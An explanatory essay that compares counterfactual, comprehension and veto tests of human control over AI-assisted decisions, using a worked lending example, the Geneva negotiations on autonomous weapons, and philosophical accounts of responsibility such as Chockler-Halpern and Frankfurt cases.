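# Counterfactual, comprehension and veto tests of human control over AI-assisted decisions

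## The three tests and a working example

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system proposes an action and a person has the job of approving, changing or rejecting it. For example, a bank's software proposes refusing a loan, and a credit officer approves the refusal. A hospital's software marks a head scan as showing a bleed, and a radiologist confirms or overrules the finding. The reviewer is the person whose approval supposedly makes the decision a human one.

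The system's output and the decision are separate. The ICO's *Definitions*, a guidance page from Britain's data protection regulator, sorts outputs into predictions (this applicant will not default), recommendations and classifications (this email is spam). An output changes nothing for the applicant until a person or other software acts on it. If software acts on it without human involvement, the ICO calls the decision fully automated. If a person considers the output along with other information and then acts, there is a "human in the loop". That description assumes that the person really considers the output, but someone judging an actual case cannot assume this.

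The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A company generally falls outside this restriction if it can show that people genuinely made the decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts without properly informing the drivers or providing adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* that this was the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law. The case concerns Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022, and Uber said it would appeal.

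Human control also matters for responsibility. When a person alone refuses a loan, the applicant knows whom to ask for an explanation, but the ICO notes that this is less clear when an AI system is involved. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and refers to control that is more than a formality. Researchers at TU Delft explain it as a way to affect the outcome so that people can take responsibility for it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so, which creates an illusion of control. Their concern is partly about safety. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. If the overseer controls nothing, people continue to rely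 on a protection that is missing.

### In, on and out of the loop

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase "human in the loop" to at least three origins. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the weapons debate, it is someone who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, someone whose feedback helps train the model. The phrase is also used loosely. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a typical definition, under which a process qualifies if it keeps human input "at some level", and dismisses it as practically meaningless.

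Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a more exact definition based on cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. They compare this person to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them, which makes the person more like a switch. In a lender's software, the difference might be a single setting that sends the decision either once the officer approves it or after an hour unless the officer objects. If the officer does nothing, lending stops under the first setting but continues under the second.

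A person is out of the loop, in the ordinary sense, when they cannot intervene before a decision takes effect. However, *Constitutive vs. Corrective* counts someone who reviews the logs each week and adjusts the system as on the loop, because that person can correct future decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has another category, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance.

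In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all practitioners described in-the-loop review as the current default, and many expected a move towards on-the-loop supervision. But being in the loop does not establish that a person controls anything. A mandatory sign-off puts someone in the loop even when it has become routine, and Baum and Laux state that a person who clicks "approve" every time without genuine judgement provides no meaningful oversight. They think a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better.

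### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A person may follow a wrong suggestion or fail to look for information that would contradict it. Mitchell and colleagues list a related effect called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own. A credit officer who sees "refuse" at the top of the screen before she opens the file is exposed to both. Under the EU's AI Act, as presented on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias.

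Rubber-stamping is approving proposals without exercising judgement on them. Automation bias is one cause, but an officer who distrusts the system may still approve everything because her manager counts completed files or because only rejections require a written justification. Repetition can also lead to rubber-stamping. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, often stop to ask the user for permission, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

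The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concludes that if a person accepts an output primarily because a machine produced it, the process is in effect equivalent to an automated one. On this view, if two officers sign the same refusal, one after checking it and the other out of deference to the software, only the second has left the decision to the machine.

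### The three tests

There are three common ways to spell out the claim that the reviewer controlled an AI-assisted decision.

- Under the counterfactual test, the reviewer controlled the decision if things would have gone differently in the relevant circumstances, for example if the AI's proposal had been wrong.
- Under the comprehension test, the reviewer controlled the decision if they understood the reasons for it and its likely effects.
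- Under the veto test, the reviewer controlled the decision if they had the authority, time, information and means to stop it in practice.

The counterfactual test concerns what would have happened if something had been different. The result depends on what that something is, and describing even a simple case takes two versions of the test. Outcome dependence means that the outcome would have been different if the reviewer had said no. Error sensitivity means that the reviewer would have rejected the proposal if it had been wrong.

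Official guidance tends to combine the three tests. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, has a single list of criteria for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should have an actual impact on the outcome, the discretion and authority to alter the decision, and suitable training to understand the system's logic and limitations. The list is a reasonable description of good practice, but it is less helpful when a reviewer meets some of the criteria and fails others. A simple example shows how easily that happens.

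### A lender and four credit officers

A lender's AI system proposes 400 decisions a day to grant or refuse a loan. One credit officer must approve each proposal before it takes effect, so the officer is in the loop. On an ordinary day, 20 proposals (5%) are wrong.

A proposal is wrong here if a competent officer, with the full file and the lender's own rules, would not have made it. For instance, the system might count a one-off bonus as regular salary and propose a loan that the applicant cannot afford. An approval may still have been correct if the borrower defaults through bad luck, such as losing her job a year later.

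The officer has 72 seconds per file in an eight-hour day without breaks. It is doubtful that anyone could review credit files properly at that speed, but the example assumes for now that the officer can. Any one of four different people might hold the job.

Officer A understands the reasons for each proposal and rejects the wrong ones, but nobody carries out her rejections. They go into a queue that no one reads, and after a day the software sends out the original decision anyway. The EDPS describes two real situations of roughly this kind. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. In Polish job centres, where software sorted job seekers into categories between 2014 and 2019, advisers had formal authority to override the result, but some local managers discouraged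 or prohibited it. (The Polish advisers also lacked training, so they are not a pure case of officer A.)

Officer B can reject any proposal, and the lender will act on his rejection. He has the full file but does not understand the reasons for the proposals, so he cannot tell a wrong one from a right one. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers in the Basque Country were in a similar position with a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner, because they often lacked the training to interpret its scores.

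Officer C understands the AI's proposals and can reject them. He opens every file and could explain it if asked, but he would approve whatever the AI proposed because he assumes it knows better. Uncritical approval can have other causes. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated welfare debt notices, many employees processed the notices without proper review, which the EDPS attributes to targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. According to the EDPS, the staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system but lacked an intention that fitted the role, which it treats as a separate condition of effective oversight.

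Officer D checks every case, understands it and would reject any wrong proposal. On a day without errors, she agrees with every proposal. She is idealised, since no real reviewer catches everything.

| Officer | Counterfactual test: outcome dependence | Counterfactual test: error sensitivity | Comprehension test | Veto test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: understands, but nobody carries out her rejections | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
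| B: can reject, but does not understand | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| C: understands and can reject, but would approve anything | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| D: checks, understands and would reject errors | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Outcome dependence and the veto test give the same results for these four people only because B, C and D have enough time and information in the example. An officer with a working "reject" button but only two seconds per file would fail the veto test but satisfy outcome dependence, because a click would still change the outcome.

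On an ordinary day, the four officers produce different results for applicants. A rejects the 20 wrong proposals, but they still take effect. Suppose B, who feels he ought to reject something, picks 20 files at random. On average, he will stop one wrong proposal and overturn 19 sound ones, so 38 applicants will get a wrong decision, compared with 20 if he had approved everything. C rejects nothing, so all 20 wrong proposals take effect, while D stops all 20.

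Two measures describe this behaviour, and neither is sufficient alone. The override rate, the share of AI proposals that the reviewer changes or rejects, is 5% for A, B and D and zero for C. The catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, is 100% for A and D, about 5% for B and zero for C. A and D match on both measures, so telling them apart requires looking at what happened to the applicants after the rejection.

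Now take a day on which all 400 proposals happen to be right. C approves 400 and so does D. Their approval records are identical, with an override rate of zero in both cases, and every applicant gets the correct decision. The catch rate is undefined, because there was nothing to catch. C and D also both understood the files and could both have stopped any of the decisions. They differ only in what they would have done with a wrong proposal, and that day's work did not include one. (A's record would look the same too, though a single rejected file from any other day would reveal her problem.)

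This makes a high rate of agreement hard to interpret. The EDPS presents the police in Durham, England, as a classic case of automation bias. They used a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending and frequently followed its recommendations. They may well have deferred to it, but careful officers with a fairly accurate tool would also agree with it often. The ICO's earlier advice, as summarised in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), was that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. On the day without errors, C and D both meet the first condition. D avoids the second only if she kept some evidence of her checking besides the approvals themselves.

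## What the autonomous weapons debate means by human control

All four credit officers see each proposal before it takes effect. An autonomous weapon may have no such reviewer, because once a commander launches it, it finds and attacks targets by itself. Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about what could still count as human control over such a weapon. Their drafts contain parts of the comprehension and veto tests, and a kind of control that none of the three tests describes well.

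### From "meaningful human control" to "human judgment"

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, its members agreed the same year to start discussing lethal autonomous weapons. The CCW's 128 member states work by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

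The phrase "meaningful human control" probably spread partly because few people would argue for meaningless control, but it leaves open how much control is enough. An early difficulty was that weapons already in service use autonomy to identify, track and prioritise targets. An officer who fires a missile at a radar contact relies on the sensor and often cannot call the missile back. Armed forces will reject any definition under which that officer lacks control, but a definition that accepts everything they already do restrains very little.

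The United States refers to human "judgment" rather than "control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023, requires designers to make sure that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when deciding to use force. The directive defines an operator as a person, so any assessment it reserves to the operator must be made by a human, as Sari (2026) points out. The wording matters because a commander can exercise judgment before launch, whereas "control" suggests some influence over the weapon afterwards.

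According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the directive also requires a system to keep to a geographic area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

Campaigners thought this wording was too loose. Peter Asaro of ICRAC, a network of academics that works on arms control for robotic weapons, told diplomats that terms such as "in-the-loop" and "appropriate levels of human judgement" were too crude to describe human control. He also warned against letting the complexity of military planning obscure whether people meaningfully assess every target.

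By 2025 delegates at the Geneva talks had settled on a third phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but did not agree on its meaning. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes technical debates about it at the September 2025 session. Human Rights Watch (2025), which had long called for meaningful human control, accepted the phrase as a related concept. A year later, a side event listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

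### What control is for

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) give human control over weapons three roles. A person should be able to prevent a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. Control should make it possible to hold someone accountable. It should also ensure that a moral agent, rather than an artificial agent, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

The right test depends partly on which of these roles matters in a given case. Someone who guards against malfunctions has to notice errors and be able to stop them, so error sensitivity and the veto test apply. For accountability, an investigator would want to know what the person understood and what they could have done. The moral role is harder to test. Officer C, who approves whatever the software proposes, does no damage on a day when all 400 proposals are right, but it is doubtful that he has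 made a moral decision about each one.

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that people who call for meaningful human control often don't say what it is for, and that the best arrangement depends on its purpose. For a lender that only wants fewer wrong decisions, a second piece of software might catch more of them than a tired credit officer, but more software will not help a lender that wants someone who can answer to the applicant.

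Amoroso and Tamburrini describe meaningful human control as a placeholder that still needs content. That content includes both the quality of human involvement, which depends on training and design, and a list of decisions that only people may make. They consider the list more important because it governs the last interaction between a person and a weapon before the weapon applies force. Many of the measures states have since discussed apply well before that moment.

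### The measures in the December 2025 text

The CCW's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which worked from a draft that its chair revised after each round of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December version of that draft, describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. Software that can only propose targets doesn't fit it, even if the person who approves them reportedly takes only seconds.

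The third section, Box III, prohibits using a weapon if its user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. These laws, also called international humanitarian law, oblige attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. Under paragraph 6, compliance requires context-appropriate human judgement and control. Paragraph 7 lists measures that states "should" take to ensure this judgement and control. The table sorts these measures by the test each fits best.

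| Measure in paragraph 7 | Closest test |
|---|---|
| A: a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations with due regard for ethics | Comprehension |
| B: those responsible can adequately anticipate the effects | Comprehension |
| B: limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | None (control set in advance) |
| C: the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | None (control set in advance) |
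| D: people can deactivate the system in time | Veto |
| D: the system destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself | None (control set in advance) |
| E: the system stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects | None (control set in advance) |

Some of these entries are debatable. A chain of command identifies who must answer for an attack but does not show that they understood anything. Measure D appears twice because the draft joins its two halves with "and/or". A drone that destroys itself after an hour would therefore comply with the measure even if nobody could stop it during that hour.

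The deactivation measure is also weaker than the full veto test. In a paper for the same group, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) said that an operator supervising an autonomous system needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so. A drone operator who has a working off switch but doesn't know what the drone is about to hit lacks the necessary awareness.

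No measure in paragraph 7 is a counterfactual test. Outcome dependence would be too easy to satisfy, because any weapon, even one that destroys a hospital, would have attacked nothing if the commander had not launched it. Error sensitivity requires a proposal that someone could reject, and an autonomous weapon need not present one. The closest provision is in Box IV, under which states should reduce automation bias as far as possible, but the draft contains no way to check whether they have done so. The draft also does not adopt the philosophical idea that a system must track human reasons.

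Comprehension gets more support elsewhere in the draft, which says states should test the weapons in realistic simulations, train the people who use them and provide understandable interfaces. These steps teach operators what a system can generally do, but not the reasons for a particular attack, which may happen after the last human decision.

### Control set in advance

Much of paragraph 7 concerns limits that someone sets before the weapon starts to operate. The lender could similarly let its software grant loans of up to €1,000 without an officer, but only to existing customers and at most 50 times a day, and lock these settings so that the software cannot change them. A credit manager might choose the limits in January and never open an applicant's file.

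For any single loan, the manager fails the comprehension test because she does not know why the software approved it. She also fails the veto test because the money leaves before she hears of the loan. Error sensitivity hardly applies, because nobody shows her a proposal. She still seems to have some control, because the software can lend no more than €50,000 a day, whatever goes wrong. If 5% of its decisions are wrong, it makes an average of 2.5 bad loans a day at full volume, and if it breaks down completely, it makes 50.

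The cap does not improve the 5%. The expert panel iPRAW made this point about weapons, where it called limits in time and space "boxed autonomy". Such limits may reduce the harm a system does inside the box, but they do not make the system more predictable.

Article 36 presents limits on duration and area as a basis for human judgement because they help a commander understand where the system will operate and what is likely to happen. A weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes will meet far fewer things its commander did not expect than one that runs the same software but searches a city for a week. Limits set in advance can make comprehension easier, though they do not guarantee it.

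Article 36 also focuses on what a weapon treats as a target. Its *Target profiles* (2020) proposes building rules around the "target profile", roughly the pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack, because the process matters more than the weapon's physical form. The organisation has also argued that a profile should not change once the system is in use. This is close to measure C. Without that measure, the other limits would do little, because the software could loosen them, for example by raising a manager's €1,000 cap on loans.

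Some military experience supports deciding earlier. CNA (2018), a report from an American defence research organisation, argues that a human decision at the trigger does not remove the risk to civilians, because people make mistakes in combat. Friendly fire caused 17% of American casualties in the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003. The report describes a more successful approach in Afghanistan, where from 2009 the international force moved some critical tasks to an earlier stage of targeting, for example by studying the normal pattern of life around a target.

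The example supports planning ahead, but it does not show that advance limits can replace later decisions, because people in Afghanistan still made those decisions. The casualty figure concerns soldiers hit by their own side, so it is only indirect evidence about harm to civilians.

The main weakness of advance control is that circumstances change. A perimeter that contained only tanks at noon may contain a bus at one o'clock. The ICRC wants to reduce this risk by restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. This would include tanks but exclude a house that soldiers are using as a command post, because it may be an ordinary house again by the time the weapon reaches it. Another response is to require people to reassess the situation after launch, which became one of the main disputes in Geneva.

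### The dispute over paragraph 36

The expert group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In the July draft of its report, paragraph 36 covered human judgement and control, including most of the measures in the table. The chair then proposed a new version in paragraphs 35 to 38. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains automatic, unofficial transcripts of the speeches, which are a better guide to the delegates' positions than to their exact words.

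The chair changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed this because it feared readers would take the old phrase to mean ongoing human control over a weapon in operation. Britain also supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls armed forces use. Pakistan objected that the new order no longer attaches "human" to "control", which could suggest that a machine might control itself. In its statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch likewise asked for "human" to apply to both judgment and control. Greece, Canada and Norway preferred the old order but would accept the new one under various conditions.

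A less visible but more important change in the chair's version let people exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine", from the expected effects of an attack, that it will comply with the laws of war. Pakistan saw this as a loophole because a government could satisfy the paragraph by making that determination in good faith before launch, regardless of its ability to constrain the weapon afterwards. Norway agreed that a decision before activation is sometimes enough, but not always, because the laws of war require constant care and a new assessment when circumstances change. Israel, by contrast, worried that the clause would require a human determination for each use.

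Ireland proposed adding that people must remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. In this report's terms, the chair's wording came close to a comprehension test that the commander takes once, before the launch. Ireland's proposal would have added a veto.

Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that Ireland's wording did not require constant control, only that if the law requires a judgement at some point, a person must be able to apply the result to the system at that point.

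Norway's answer seems right as far as it goes. The operator of an air-defence system may have made the necessary judgement when switching it on, and need not make another in the four seconds a missile takes to approach. If air traffic control then sends a passenger plane through the area, the operator needs a way to stop the system. A difficult case remains when the law requires a new judgement but the weapon acts too fast for anyone to make one. Using the weapon there would apparently be unlawful under Norway's reading.

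Delegates also disagreed about how binding the measures should be. The ICRC called them a minimum baseline and opposed presenting them as optional. It pointed out that they contain no thresholds, such as a maximum area, and that several only require the user to be *able* to do something. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Israel wanted to describe them as tools that states could use "where appropriate". Russia has long argued that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. There is a reasonable case for flexibility, since a naval gun and a drone over a town need different limits, but a state that chose both the measures and the standard for judging them could easily meet that standard.

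The ICRC, Nigeria and Norway all asked the chair to restore a limit on the number of engagements. Norway argued that a system's results are more likely to stay in line with what the commander intended if it has to stop for a new authorisation after a set number of attacks. The lender's cap of 50 loans would work the same way if someone had to look at the day's results before the software could start again.

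### The adopted report and the November decision

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to that morning's United Nations transcript, he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, because delegates could not agree whether it should say "shall" or "should". The old paragraph 36 therefore became paragraph 35. By the next evening paragraph 36 apparently held the list of measures, since Türkiye referred to its subparagraph D when discussing mission parameters.

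The group adopted the report by consensus. It is dated 4 September, although the meeting ended early the next day (the chair had proposed to "stop the clock"). According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final version still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. The reversed order, with "control" first, probably survived too, since Türkiye's statement shortly before the adoption mentioned references to "control and human judgment" throughout the text.

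Human Rights Watch describes the result as significantly watered down and says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The group removed references to design and development, narrowed the scope from international law in general to the laws of war, and cut the mention of ethical considerations. It also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Chile had already complained about the loss of explainability on the afternoon of 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript.

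These cuts mostly affect comprehension. A commander still has to judge the effects of an attack, but the report no longer mentions several properties that would help with that judgment. Without the reference to ethics, it also offers less support for the idea that control should keep moral decisions with humans.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond the existing laws of war and do not require constant direct control at every phase. Türkiye also holds that a weapon may act autonomously, for instance to navigate or protect itself, within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier. On this view, human control is one way to comply with existing law, and a state may comply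 by other means. The ICRC also says that it is not proposing a new rule, but it reads existing law as already requiring people to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in each specific attack.

The report's definition of an autonomous weapon also makes it harder to identify the responsible person. It covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that could find, choose and attack a target, and kill someone, without an operator stepping in. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that in a network of sensors and software, the components that find, confirm and attack a target may change with the circumstances, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. If so, a commander could hardly be said to understand the system beforehand.

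The chair did clarify that people planning an attack determine the group of targets themselves if they pick out a particular formation. If they specify a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. This distinction would also be useful outside warfare. A loan officer who selects 30 applications for refusal has decided each of those cases, but one who tells the software to refuse "high-risk applicants" has only set a rule.

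The report went to a conference of the CCW's members in November. Support for a treaty had been growing. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, and by the middle of the conference Stop Killer Robots counted 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the delegates could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

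Ziegler describes the outcome as only a minimal consensus. Russia and the United States, among others, had opposed new binding rules and argued that existing law was enough. So no treaty currently contains an agreed test of human control over these weapons, and checking compliance with one would be another problem.

### Too many meanings, or a ban under another name

The philosopher Scott Robbins objects that "meaningful human control" has too many meanings, and much in the Geneva record supports him. Different delegates who endorsed some form of human control had in mind a commander who foresees the weapon's effects, an operator who can switch it off, or an engineer who set its limits months earlier. These people would need different training and equipment, and an investigator would look for different evidence about each.

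Norway defended the broad phrase "human judgment and control", arguing that it gives intuitive guidance, and would have preferred to build a common understanding of what it does and does not mean. That is reasonable for diplomats, who need wording that many governments can accept before they settle the details, but the phrase is less helpful for judging whether a particular person controlled a particular attack. For that, it seems better to replace it with separate questions about foresight, the ability to stop the weapon and the limits set beforehand.

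Other critics suspect that requiring human control is a ban under another name. If an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, and control means human intervention in those tasks, then no autonomous weapon can meet the requirement. Singapore made a version of this argument when it objected to Ireland's proposal.

The ICRC avoids the contradiction by asking for control over a weapon's effects instead of direct control over the weapon. Such a requirement would exclude only some weapons. A missile-defence system that protects a ship for an hour in an empty area could pass, while a drone that hunts for vehicles across a city for a week probably could not. Some supporters of the requirement also openly call for outright bans. The ICRC (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and Human Rights Watch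 wants the same, though it was willing to leave that ban to later negotiations.

Opponents of a ban also argue that it could lead to more deaths. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2018 American white paper suggested that automated target identification and selection could help weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The retired general David Deptula argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that well-designed autonomous weapons can help experienced operators use force more ethically, and that banning or overregulating them would be counterproductive.

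If these predictions are right, they weaken the case for human control as a safeguard against malfunctions, because a person who intervenes might make the outcome worse. They do less to weaken the case for the other two roles that Amoroso and Tamburrini describe. A more accurate weapon will still sometimes kill the wrong people, and someone will have to answer for it. Greater accuracy also does not settle whether a machine should decide to kill at all.

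## Counterfactual definitions: which difference has to be shown

A credit officer, unlike the commander of an autonomous weapon, has a proposal in front of her, so it makes sense to ask whether she would have decided differently. But "would have decided differently" is ambiguous. A lender might defend a refusal by saying its officer would have decided differently if the software had made a mistake. The applicant's lawyer might reply that the officer would have decided differently without seeing the proposal, so the software really made the decision. Both can be right about the same refusal, for instance if the software flagged a debt the officer would otherwise have missed.

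### Three comparisons

Let P be the AI's proposal, R the reviewer's verdict on it (approve or reject) and O the outcome for the applicant.

- Outcome dependence compares O when the reviewer approves with O when the reviewer rejects.
- AI influence compares the decision the reviewer reaches after seeing P with the one they would have reached without it. There is nothing to approve or reject without a proposal, so R here has to mean the decision itself: grant or refuse.
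- Error sensitivity compares how often the reviewer rejects wrong proposals with how often they reject right ones. In symbols, it is Pr(R = reject | P wrong) − Pr(R = reject | P right).

The subtraction matters because an officer who rejects every proposal has a perfect catch rate but also rejects every sound proposal, so his error sensitivity is zero.

The table applies the three comparisons to an ordinary day with 400 proposals, 20 of which are wrong. The figures for AI influence depend on what each officer would do without the AI, so the table assumes that A, C and D would reach the right decision from the file, while B would toss a coin.

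| Officer | Outcome dependence: files where R changes O | AI influence: files decided differently because of P | Error sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: understands, but nobody carries out her rejections | 0 | 0 | 100% − 0% = 100 points |
| B: can reject, but does not understand | 400 | About 200 | 5% − 5% = 0 |
| C: understands and can reject, but would approve anything | 400 | 20 | 0% − 0% = 0 |
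| D: checks, understands and would reject errors | 400 | 0 | 100% − 0% = 100 points |

High outcome dependence and high error sensitivity are both evidence of control, but AI influence is harder to interpret. The software makes C worse, because he would have got all 20 of those files right without it. It makes B much better, because he gets 38 decisions wrong when he sees the proposals and would get about 200 wrong alone. A is free of AI influence but still controls nothing. AI influence therefore seems most useful for the narrower question of whether the judgement was the reviewer's own.

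### The problem of agreement

Counting only the files where the final decision differs from the one the software would have sent out by itself is a poor way to measure a reviewer's control. On an ordinary day, D would get credit for 20 files out of 400. B would also get credit for 20, although 19 of his changes are mistakes. On a day when every proposal is right, D would get no credit, because a careful reviewer leaves correct proposals unchanged.

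The shortcut also makes D's control depend on the quality of the software. If the vendor cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.5%, she will change two files a day instead of 20. By this measure she will have lost nine-tenths of her control, although she checks the files as before. A lender that wanted to show human control could buy worse software, or set a quota of rejections that B could fill without reading anything.

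Outcome dependence and error sensitivity avoid this problem because neither requires the reviewer to have changed anything. If D had rejected a sound proposal, the applicant would have received a different answer, and if the proposal had been wrong, D would have rejected it. The British regulator's draft criterion that a reviewer should have an "actual impact" on the outcome makes more sense as a requirement of outcome dependence, since requiring a changed result would be unfair to D.

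### When several people decide

Outcome dependence can fail as a test when more than one person decides. Suppose three officers vote on large loans and all three vote to refuse one. Any one of them would have been outvoted if she alone had voted differently, so the simple comparison implies that nobody's vote mattered.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern deal with this by counting how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on one person. If N is the smallest number of such changes, that person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). When a candidate wins an election 6–5, every supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before a given vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 1001–0 victory, it is 1/501. For each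 of the three officers, one colleague would have to switch, so each has a degree of 1/2.

A person's degree of responsibility depends on which changes the model allows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses a voter with one vote and another who controls 1,000. If the large voter can split her votes 500–500, that one change would make the small voter decisive, so his degree of responsibility is 1/2. If she must cast them as a block, he can never be decisive, and his degree is zero.

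Officer A's approvals raise the same difficulty. Her verdict would matter if somebody read the queue of rejections. That is one change, so her approvals get a degree of 1/2 in a model that allows it and zero in a model that treats the unread queue as fixed. Whoever applies the formula must first decide whether somebody could realistically have read the queue.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is roughly the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they know. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. They add that a legal argument may depend on what a person should have known. On this approach, an officer who carelessly approves a bad refusal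 could deserve blame even if, unknown to her, nobody would have acted on her decision to reject it.

Chockler and Halpern say their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgement seems to need. The definitions also do not solve the main problem for reviewers who work alone, because C and D both have a degree of 1 for every proposal they approve.

### An intervener who never acts

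On a day when all 400 proposals are right, officer A approves each of them for good reasons. The lender would have ignored a rejection, but officer A never made one. It is unclear whether her lack of power to block a proposal made any difference to her responsibility that day.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a case with a similar structure in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). He used it to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide, and he can force the decision by a threat, by hypnosis or by interfering with Jones's brain. He prefers not to reveal his involvement, so he will intervene only if Jones is about to decide otherwise.

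Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt argues that he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a machine could take Black's place. He would excuse people only if the sole reason they acted was that they could not have done otherwise.

If an officer in A's position approves an unfair refusal because she thinks it is right, she cannot escape responsibility by showing that the lender would have ignored her rejection. She did not know or care about that when she approved. It would be different if she had thought the refusal unfair and signed only because she knew objecting was useless.

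Frankfurt's case is not an exact match, because Black would change Jones's decision, whereas the lender only ignores A's. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, has a closer example. A driver steers to the right without knowing that the steering is broken and would have taken the car to the right whatever the driver did. Fischer says this driver has "guidance control" but lacks "regulative control", the power to send the car somewhere else. Officer A seems to have guidance control over the proposals she approves, but not regulative control.

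Many philosophers reject Frankfurt's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) sets out an influential objection. Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, earlier causes have determined what Jones does, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise.

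Defenders have replied with cases in which Black needs no such sign. In one example, something has already blocked every other decision in Jones's brain without affecting how he deliberates. Critics answer that this blockage may itself determine his decision.

Officer A's case avoids this dispute because the software doesn't have to predict anything; it would disregard a rejection only after she made it. But that also makes her case weaker evidence against the principle, because she could still have decided to reject. Someone could therefore hold her responsible for deciding to approve but not for the outcome, which she couldn't have avoided.

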